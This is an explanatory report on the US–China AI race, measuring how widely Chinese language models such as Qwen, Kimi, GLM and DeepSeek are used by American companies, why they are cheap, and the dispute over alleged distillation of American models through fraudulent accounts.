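# The US–China AI race and the popularity of Chinese models in the United States

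## What does it mean for a Chinese AI model to be popular in America?

A Chinese AI model is one developed by a company based in China, regardless of who runs it or where the servers are. The best known are language models, which take in text and often images, and produce answers, reports or computer code. Chinese models became widely known in the United States in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released R1. Its ability and efficiency shocked investors. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more market value in one day than any company had before in US stock market history, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025).

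Later releases have set off similar surges of attention. *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reported in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese model to reach the world's top three on a major benchmark for comparing models. Two House committees had already opened an inquiry in April into the rental platform Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, because both companies build products on Chinese models. The committees added the delivery company DoorDash in July.

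"Popularity" here covers very different kinds of use. A student may type questions into a Chinese company's phone app, while a bank's engineers may run a modified copy of a Chinese model on a server in Virginia. Understanding why the difference matters requires some vocabulary.

### Weights, tokens and APIs

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and from then on they determine its output for any given input. M4, the newest model from the Chinese startup MiniMax, has 2.74 trillion weights but uses only 66 billion of them at each step. Many Chinese developers favor this design, called a "mixture of experts", because a very large model then needs only a fraction of the computation its size would suggest.

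The steps are tokens, which are units of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes one after another. Developers also set prices by the token. Moonshot AI, another Chinese startup, charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a company that sends in a 3,000-token document and gets back a 500-token summary pays about 1.1 cents. Chinese models are not always cheaper. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

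Businesses usually pay such prices for access through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to a model someone else runs. Willison tried the new Kimi this way, using a single typed command to ask Moonshot's server for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. The server ran the model and returned the drawing, and Willison never had a copy of the model.

In early November, Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That made it an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service or licensed partners. Most of the best-known American models are closed, but so is Qwen4-Max, which the Chinese technology company Alibaba launched the same month. Earlier Qwen flagships were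 open, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Whether a model is Chinese and whether it is open are therefore separate questions, though American debate often treats them as one.

Open-weight models are also only partly open. Developers seldom publish the training data or the code behind a model, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, so users can test a downloaded model's outputs but cannot look up what went into it. Some licenses also set conditions. DeepSeek's R1 came with one of the most permissive licenses in software, but the license for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model. Size also limits who can run a model. At one byte per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary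 computer's memory can hold. Many users of the largest open-weight models therefore turn to a hosting provider, a company that runs the models on its own servers and sells access.

People often train downloaded weights further, producing a derivative model. Singapore's national AI program, for example, decided to build its flagship language model on Alibaba's Qwen3. Derivatives make Chinese models hard to count. The House Committee on Homeland Security warned in the report on its joint inquiry that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed" and passed into other products with no sign of its origin.

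A model can also inherit abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains it on another model's outputs. DeepSeek used R1's step-by-step answers to train much smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion weights, that were cheaper to run. It built some of them on Qwen and others on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. The Llama versions combine an American base model with further training by a Chinese company, so whether they count as Chinese depends on the definition. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, call distillation legitimate and useful in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), but accuse six Chinese companies of using it on American models in breach of the owners' terms.

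### Three ways to use a Chinese model

The simplest way to use a Chinese model is through the developer's own app or website. Everything the user types goes to the developer's servers, and the developer decides what comes back. A House committee that investigated DeepSeek concluded that the company sends Americans' data to China and covertly alters its results to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. Those are the findings of one committee with a strong view of China. But whoever runs the server for any app, from any country, can read the messages, filter the answers, and replace the model overnight.

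An American company can build a product on a Chinese model through the developer's API. Customers see an American product, but the company's software sends some of their requests to the Chinese developer's server, and the company pays by the token. The developer still runs the model and can change it, but the American company writes the instructions that go with each request, chooses how much customer data to include, and can discard an answer it dislikes.

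The remaining way to use a Chinese model is to download its weights and run them on American servers. The developer then receives none of the users' messages and usually no money. Even the committees investigating this practice list competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization among the reasons for American companies to choose these models, in their letter in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Whoever runs the weights can also retrain them and sell the result under a new name.

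| Way of using the model | Who receives the user's data | Who is paid | Who controls the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | The Chinese developer | The Chinese developer, if the user pays at all | The Chinese developer |
| Developer's API | The American company, and the Chinese developer for whatever the company sends on | The Chinese developer, by the token | The Chinese developer runs the model; the American company sets instructions and screens the output |
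| Downloaded weights on American servers | The American company or its hosting provider | The hosting provider, if there is one; the Chinese developer only if its license demands it | The American operator, starting from what the Chinese developer trained in |

Moving a Chinese model to a server in Virginia does not change its weights, so any tendency it learned in training, such as avoiding certain political subjects, remains until someone trains it out. Any separate filter that the developer runs around the model in its own app does not move with it. The same model can therefore answer differently in the app than on an American server, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

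A single Chinese model can reach Americans as an app, an API and a download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced in October that the model was available as an app and an API, with the weights to follow. Qwen4-Max is closed, so it cannot be downloaded. Official statements tend to overlook these differences. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) treats "open-weight, and API-accessible systems" as one common danger, although an API request goes to the Chinese developer's server and a request to a downloaded copy does not.

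### The main developers

Five companies account for most of the Chinese models that come up in the American debate. As of early December 2026 their latest models are these:

- DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, released V4.1-Flash-1017 on October 17, an update to a model of 552 billion weights that China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) describes as a smaller system with lower running costs.
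- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November, a closed model of 2.4 trillion weights and the newest flagship of its Qwen family.
- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and its K3.1 Pro is the existing 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, as Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains.
- Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University that also goes by its older name, Zhipu, makes the GLM models and opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service in November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).
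- MiniMax launched M4 at the start of December and plans to release the weights some weeks later, as ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reported.

These companies compete hard with one another. When DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September, it advertised benchmark wins over Kimi and GLM as well as over some American models. Alibaba has invested in both Moonshot and Z.ai, so their ownership overlaps. Ties to the Chinese state vary. Z.ai has state entities among its funders, whereas DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and won high-level political recognition only after its models had become famous. All of these companies are still subject to Chinese law, but "China" is an imprecise name for whoever sets a model's price or decides whether to release its weights.

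### Three claims about popularity

Each surge of interest in these models has prompted three claims:

1. The influence claim: Chinese models will spread Beijing's views among the Americans who use them.
2. The market claim: Chinese models will take customers and revenue from American AI companies.
3. The race claim: the success of Chinese models shows that the United States is losing a contest with China over AI.

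Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* excerpts a CNBC report in which a State Department spokesperson said the models "are designed to advance Beijing's narratives". More often, claims about the AI race, the market and Chinese influence are made together. When the House inquiry began, Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) quoted a sentence from the committees accusing China of trying to "undercut U.S. leadership", weaken American alternatives, and plant technology aligned with the Communist Party in the software that American businesses depend on. The inquiry was prompted by the Airbnb chief executive's remark that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen.

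The influence claim holds only if the model's answers on political subjects are slanted, Americans see those answers, and the answers change some minds. Airbnb's use of Qwen is not direct evidence about any of these conditions. A model that sorts refund requests can process billions of tokens without producing a sentence about Taiwan. Conversely, an app with a few thousand American users could be full of propaganda without taking noticeable revenue from anyone.

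The market claim is true only if American companies lose sales. If a startup downloads GLM when it would otherwise have paid OpenAI, OpenAI loses that revenue. It would lose the same amount if the startup downloaded a model from the French company Mistral, so the model's politics are irrelevant to this claim. It is also unclear which American companies to count. Cheap models hurt firms that sell closed models, but they help firms that build products on top of them, such as Anysphere, and hosting providers earn money from them directly. If one of these firms retrained a Chinese model to remove its political slant and sold it widely, the influence claim would weaken and the threat to closed-model companies would grow.

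The claim that the two countries are in a race is partly about capability, and popularity is a poor measure of capability. Meinhardt and colleagues write that R1 appealed to users because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and "good enough for many use cases", even though it was not the best model for every purpose. Test scores are better evidence because they don't depend on how many Americans use a model. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Willison reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. These scores give some indication of how close the two countries' models were in October 2026. Even a precise measure of the gap would not show whether the race has a finish line or what the loser would lose.

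The claims could still be connected. If American developers lost enough revenue, they might have less to spend on research, and their lead might shrink. If American businesses came to depend on Chinese models, Chinese developers might gain some leverage over them. The Homeland Security Committee argues that what is "cheap to adopt can become costly to depend on", and points to new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Both worries are reasonable, but each adds a causal step that needs its own evidence, such as how much of a laboratory's research budget depends on the customers it is losing, or how hard it would be for a company like Airbnb to switch models.

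## How popular have Chinese models become in the United States?

Estimates of the Chinese share of American AI use run from under 4% to about 60%. The low figure is the share of American enterprises' spending on models, and the high one is the share of tokens that American companies send through a single marketplace. Both can be right, because Chinese models process a lot of text for little money. Other common figures count downloads, or businesses that pay a certain kind of supplier.

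Most of the public attention to Chinese models has come in two bursts, first in January 2025, when Americans downloaded DeepSeek's app and investors panicked, and again in the summer of 2026, when American companies began moving real work onto Chinese models.

### DeepSeek's app in January 2025

By Monday, January 27, 2025, DeepSeek's chat app had passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek AI tops app charts in US, Europe*. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock index, fell more than 2% in that day's trading, and Nvidia had a record loss of nearly $600 billion. Bloomberg's *China’s DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's claim to have built its model cheaply also moved shares in Asia. The Japanese company Advantest, which makes machines for testing chips, slumped, while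 Chinese firms with links to DeepSeek surged. Investors worried that AI might need fewer expensive chips than they had assumed, a concern that did not depend on Americans installing the app.

A top chart position is weak evidence of use because it reflects recent downloads and does not measure how many people came back the following week. Some people could not access DeepSeek's app at all on the day it reached number one. The app had a partial outage, repeated attempts to log in through Google failed, and DeepSeek was investigating why only people with mainland Chinese phone numbers could use the service.

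American businesses showed much less interest in Chinese models than the chart suggests. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models received only 4.5% of the tokens that US companies sent through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, according to CNBC figures cited by Quartz. Even in late November 2025, MiniMax's M2 was the only Chinese model among the platform's nine most used, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

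### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in summer 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 at a favorable time, in mid-June 2026. Shortly before, the Trump administration had put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which kept both offline for more than two weeks (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*). On a test of agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, GLM-5.2 scored within one percentage point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at about a fifth of the price.

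At Vercel, which hosts websites and gives developers access to AI models, the daily volume of GLM-5.2 tokens grew about 27-fold in the model's first full week, and the number of customers using it grew about 80-fold. These multiples are large partly because a new model has few users on its first day. A comparison with other new models is more informative, since they also start with few users. Harpreet Arora, who runs Vercel's infrastructure for AI agents, told CNBC that no other model the company tracked in 2026 had caught on as quickly.

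Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and AI and chip stocks briefly dipped again. Sensor Tower, a market intelligence firm cited by Chan and O'Brien, estimates that Kimi was downloaded more than 930,000 times worldwide in the week after the release, including about 86,000 times in the United States. The US figure was up 387% from the previous week, which implies only about 18,000 downloads that week. Even after the increase, there was roughly one download for every 4,000 Americans. Moonshot still had to suspend new subscriptions temporarily because demand had nearly exhausted its capacity, though this can happen to a company with few servers even without an enormous number of customers.

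The bigger change was inside companies. In June, Lindy, a San Francisco startup with 25 employees, switched its default model from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4. It had been spending more each month on model access than on payroll, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型* (2026), a Chinese report on American business use. Lindy said its costs fell by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for all its engineers and moved routine work such as code review and document summaries off OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Its AI spending fell by almost half while its token use kept growing.

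Those two companies were willing to talk about saving money, so they may not be typical. Broader data is available, but each source covers an unrepresentative part of the market.

### What OpenRouter's figures measure

OpenRouter is the most quoted source because it records which model handles each request and what the customer pays. Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. Their share passed 30% in the week of February 8, 2026 and stayed above it in every later week that CNBC covered, peaking at 46%. In late July, Bloomberg put the share at roughly 60%. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) repeated Bloomberg's figure and cited an estimate by GuruFocus, a financial data site, of 63% for the first week of July.

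CNBC's peak of 46% and Bloomberg's 60% seem to be only weeks apart. GLM-5.2 may explain the increase, though the two outlets may also have defined "US companies" differently. Either way, the trend is clearly upward.

The autumn figures cover OpenRouter's customers worldwide, with no separate share for Americans. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of all tokens on the platform in the week of November 23, up from 31% a year earlier. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), using the same data, reports that seven of the ten largest open-weight developers were Chinese and that those seven accounted for 87% of open-weight tokens over the last eight weeks of the period. Multiplying the two percentages gives a Chinese share of roughly two-thirds of all tokens (0.78 × 0.87 ≈ 0.68), not counting any closed Chinese models. Yicai Global's count for the week ending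 November 22 is lower, at 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens (53%), but it includes only the six Chinese models in the top nine, so it is best read as a minimum.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they are developers who want to compare models and switch between them, so they are the most likely to notice a cheaper one. A bank that has signed a contract with OpenAI has little reason to send its requests through a marketplace. According to Yicai Global, the platform's data exclude model developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps and websites. The data therefore miss most ordinary use of ChatGPT and Claude, along with some use of Chinese models, such as by companies that download Qwen and run it themselves. The missing use of American models is probably much larger, but OpenRouter's data can't confirm this.

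The platform has also grown so quickly that its percentages are hard to compare over time. It processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of December 1, 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, about 46 times as many, so almost all of the later traffic is new. Some of it comes from companies like Lindy that replaced an American model with a Chinese one. Some of it is work that nobody would have paid to have a model do at last year's prices, which can raise the Chinese share without any American developer losing a customer.

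Counting tokens also gives great weight to software agents. An agent calls a model repeatedly to finish one task, and at each step it usually resends everything that has happened so far. If a task takes ten steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens of new material, the agent sends 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000. The total is 55,000 tokens, of which only 10,000 were new. The ratio of total to new tokens is much higher for longer tasks.

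In October, the average request from an agent on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from an account that behaved like a person. By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. OpenRouter attributes the rise of open-weight models largely to this kind of work. This is plausible, because price matters more to customers who are paying to run the same text through a model dozens of times. A 60% share of tokens could correspond to a much smaller share of the questions people ask, and it is not a measure of how many American companies use the models.

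### What the money shows

Closed models handled about a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens in late November but accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending. Open models account for a smaller share of spending among American enterprises than they do on OpenRouter.

The main evidence is a survey in *2026* (2026), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. In September 2026, the polling company Morning Consult questioned about 400 American business decision-makers who together controlled more than $4 billion in AI spending. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the results, reports that over the previous year the open-weight share of enterprise tokens rose from 11% to 19%, while the open-weight share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. The spending share fell despite greater use because the average price of open models dropped by about two-thirds,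 to $0.13 per million tokens, less than a fifth of the $0.70 price of closed models.

Chinese models accounted for 89% of the open-weight spending. Kimi alone had 61%, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, GLM with 11% and Qwen with 3%. Meta's Llama, the most popular American family, had 7%. Open-weight models made up only 4% of what these enterprises spent on models, so the Chinese share of the total was about 3.6%, although Chinese headlines emphasized the 89%. If Chinese models had a similar share of open-weight tokens, they processed about 17% of all the enterprises' tokens.

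Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in figures showing that closed models earn nearly all the money. This is less of a worry because OpenRouter, which sells access to both open and closed models, found the same pattern. The survey can also miss Chinese models because managers can report only what they know about. A company that pays for an American coding tool built on a Chinese model, for example, will record the expense as American software.

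Menlo's figures also show how small OpenRouter is. By September, enterprises were using about 2.9 quadrillion open-weight tokens a month, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). OpenRouter processed 3.13 quadrillion tokens in a full year across all models.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, has data on which AI suppliers its customers pay. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of the customers that bought any AI in July 2026 paid a model-serving platform, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms sell access to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, but a business that pays one may be using only Llama, an American model. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of all Ramp customers paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 56.8% of all customers paid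 for AI, so the 6.1% for model-serving platforms would be about 3.5% of all customers.

Counting businesses is also a distorted measure of popularity, because it gives a dental practice with one ChatGPT subscription the same weight as a company spending millions. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses generate 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. If a few of those businesses switched to Chinese models, the adoption figures would barely change.

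A single company can look very Chinese or hardly Chinese at all, depending on the measure. Suppose a software firm uses 10 billion tokens a month. It sends 8 billion to Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, for sorting support tickets and summarizing documents, and 2 billion to Anthropic's Fable 5, for its hardest programming. Nolan gives the prices as of August: $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for the Chinese model, and roughly $10 per million tokens for Fable 5. If 95% of the GLM tokens are input, the monthly bill looks like this:

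| Model | Tokens | Cost | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8 billion | $1,340 | 80% | 6% |
| Fable 5 | 2 billion | $20,000 | 20% | 94% |

If the firm instead ran a downloaded Chinese model on servers it already owned, it would pay no one for those 8 billion tokens. Chinese models would then account for none of its spending on models but still 80% of its tokens.

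### Downloads and the "80%" claim

Open model weights are free, so some analysts count downloads instead of payments. *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found in March 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads of open models. Two House committees used the same percentage in November as a measure of how widely the models had spread in the American economy. But Hugging Face serves users worldwide, and downloads don't measure how much a model is used. A student who tries a small model once and deletes it adds one to the count, and so does a hosting provider that serves the model to thousands of customers. Automated systems can also download the same files many times. The 41% figure is decent evidence that developers are interested in Chinese models, but it is a poor measure of how much Americans use them.

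An even larger number has circulated for more than a year. As eWeek reported it, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that 80% of developers worldwide who use open-source tools are building with Chinese models. The number appears to come from Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, who told The Economist in August 2025 that when a startup seeking money from the firm had an open model in its product, there was about an 80% chance the model was Chinese. That is one investor's impression of the startups that approached his firm, and it excludes those that use only closed models. If a quarter of startups used open models, 80% of those would be a fifth of all startups.

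People who repeat the claim tend to shorten "80% of startups using open models" to "80% of startups", just as they turn 89% of open-weight spending into 89% of the market. The original claim is plausible, and Menlo's survey supports a similar claim for larger companies. Chinese developers dominate American use of open-weight models by every available measure.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The most detailed evidence on individual companies comes from Congress. Over seven months, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China collected documents, written answers and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They published their findings on November 20, 2026, and called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages,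 found no allegation in those pages that any of the companies had broken a law.

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a service provider's servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that it had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing.

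Airbnb's heavy use of Qwen barely shows up in data on spending, API traffic or downloads. If each support case takes 3,000 tokens to read and summarize, which is only a guess, the summaries alone use 750 million tokens a day. At Menlo's average price for open models, that would cost about $100 a day. Airbnb runs its own copy of Qwen, so these requests do not pass through OpenRouter, and they might account for only a handful of downloads on Hugging Face.

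DoorDash has used a wider range of Chinese models. Its engineers have downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs for each family. That puts the total at $125,000 or more, which is consistent with anything from a few experiments to a large operation. DoorDash, too, had paid no Chinese developer, which suggests that it runs downloaded weights itself or uses a hosting provider. In July its chief technology officer, Andy Fang, called a Moonshot model "better quality" at a "cheaper cost".

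Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, by further training Kimi, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and sells the result under its own name. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that Anysphere advertised Composer 2 at launch as performing on par with leading American systems at a lower cost, and disclosed only later that it was based on Kimi. According to the House committees, the public found out because an independent developer had identified the underlying model. 观察者网 reported that Fireworks, a hosting provider, supplied computing for part of the training, but that does not establish where the finished model runs when a customer uses Cursor.

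Of the three companies, DoorDash gave the committees the clearest estimate of how quickly it could stop using Chinese models. It said that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. IANS and Bot Mutiny report no such estimate for Airbnb or Anysphere. Airbnb would presumably have to customize a different model with its own support records and test it before using it with guests. Switching would be harder for Anysphere because Composer 2 is a Chinese model with further training. Anysphere would have to repeat that training on a new base model, and the resulting product might be worse.

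eWeek describes the general problem as startups having spent months writing code, prompts and tools around particular Chinese models. DoorDash's answer points to something less uniform. A request to summarize a document can go to a different model tomorrow if the developer changes a setting. A model that a company has retrained, and on which other software depends, is much harder to replace. A count of Chinese models in use therefore gives no direct measure of dependence, and 25 families could be easier to abandon than one.

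### What do Americans use these models for?

Companies in the United States use Chinese models mostly for routine work with text and code. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies in the House committees' three cases used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. Coinbase similarly lists code review and document summaries as its uses. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and other information to professionals, has adapted Qwen into an in-house model for document review that it previously did with Claude.

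Programming is probably the largest category. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, while customer support's share had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. These figures cover AI from every country, but Kharazian expects customer service to favor cheaper and faster models, and Airbnb's use of Qwen fits this. The growth of agents on OpenRouter also suggests demand for cheaper models, because an agent that reads files, runs tests and tries again uses many tokens and seldom needs the best model for all of them.

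Some of the work done with Chinese models is more demanding. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, trained Kimi K3 further to build Harvey Tenet. Harvey says the new model beat both the original Kimi and the leading American systems on complex legal tasks. Harvey had previously built its product on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Few companies seem to use Chinese models for everything. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Sataua that firms were trying them for particular tasks, and that a company could easily use an open model for one job and Claude for another. Lindy, which moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, is probably an exception.

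Individual users are harder to study. Chan and O'Brien interviewed Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, who used GLM-5.2 to manage a calendar, documents and email before moving many daily tasks to Kimi K3. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, preferred DeepSeek for finding business leads. Both work in technology and chose these models deliberately, so they may have little in common with people who installed Kimi because it was in the news. Those users are also the most likely to ask a Chinese app about politics or history, but the download figures don't show what they type.

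## Why are Chinese models cheap and open, and will they stay so?

The price of a model's output has to cover the cost of running the model and, eventually, the research and training behind it. A Chinese developer can charge less if it runs its models more cheaply, spends less on developing them, or if someone else pays part of its costs. How long prices stay low depends on which of these matters most.

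Prices for Chinese models vary widely. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, and $50 from Anthropic's Fable (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot charged about 17 times as much as DeepSeek, while Anthropic charged only 3.3 times as much as Moonshot.

Some of that spread reflects differences in quality, so a fairer comparison uses models of similar ability. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compares two such models as of January 2026. Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, averaging input and output prices. That leaves a roughly fourfold price difference to explain.

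### Design, margins and subsidies

The best-documented saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight used. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the computation it would need if it used them all. A server still has to hold every weight in memory, because the next token may need different experts, so the design saves most when a provider handles many requests at once.

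This design explains why a model with a trillion weights can sell for about a dollar per million tokens. It explains much less of the price gap between Chinese and American models because, as Luong notes, leading developers in both countries now use it. American models may still use more weights per token, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish those numbers for their closed models.

Margins probably explain more. Only Anthropic and its partners can sell Fable, so Anthropic can charge well above the running cost and spend the difference on research. Z.ai has less freedom to do this with GLM-5.2, because any hosting provider can download the weights and sell the model without having paid to develop it. If Z.ai charges much more than the running cost, customers can buy from another host instead. Competition among hosts therefore pushes the price of an open model toward the cost of running it,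 regardless of what the developer spent on training.

State support can cover only a small part of the running cost. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half, but electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Renting one Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the chip and its cooling draw two kilowatts at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for 20 cents of that, and halving the power bill saves about 1.4%. The saving is probably larger on less efficient Chinese chips, though nowhere near fourfold. Data centers in those three regions were also running at only 20–30% of capacity, which raises the cost of each token.

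Public money matters more for developing models than for running them. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. Beijing also subsidizes Chinese customers' use of models and buys licenses outright. Meinhardt and colleagues write that the government has mostly paid for engineering education, research and computing infrastructure rather than subsidizing open-weight developers directly. Some local governments now offer such developers tailored support. All this aid helps companies survive while they lose money, but it does not lower the server costs of an American host running GLM in Virginia.

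### What did DeepSeek's $5.6 million pay for?

The DeepSeek surge of January 2025 led many Americans to believe that the company had built a rival to ChatGPT for under $6 million. The number comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it later trained further to make R1. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. DeepSeek says in the report that this covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research or experiments with designs and data. The figure also excludes salaries.

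DeepSeek's cost figure covers one training run and leaves out the experiments that preceded it. If a laboratory spends $50 million on experiments and then $6 million on the run that works, its model costs $56 million. Investors who compared DeepSeek's figure with an American company's annual budget should have compared it with the cost of one American training run.

The effect of training cost on the price of a token also depends on how many tokens the cost is spread over. A training cost of $5.6 million adds 56 cents per million tokens if it is spread over ten trillion tokens, but only about half a cent if it is spread over a quadrillion. Popularity therefore makes a low price easier to sustain, provided that the developer gets paid for the tokens.

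Chinese startups seem to spend far less than their American rivals, even counting their whole research programs. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Some of the difference arises because followers can read the leaders' papers and avoid their failed approaches. American companies and officials say much of the rest comes from copying.

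### The distillation dispute

American labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions, but they object to Chinese companies training on American models' answers in breach of the terms of service. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek.

The most detailed public accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February. It describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes them to three companies:

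| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool and computer use, and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete, which produces examples for training a model to reason. In others, it had Claude grade answers. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and is trained to favor those that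 received high grades. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, infrastructure and the data attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It published totals and an approximate sample prompt but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in making the accusation, since it competes with Moonshot and supports export controls on chips. But its claims are specific, and the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September.

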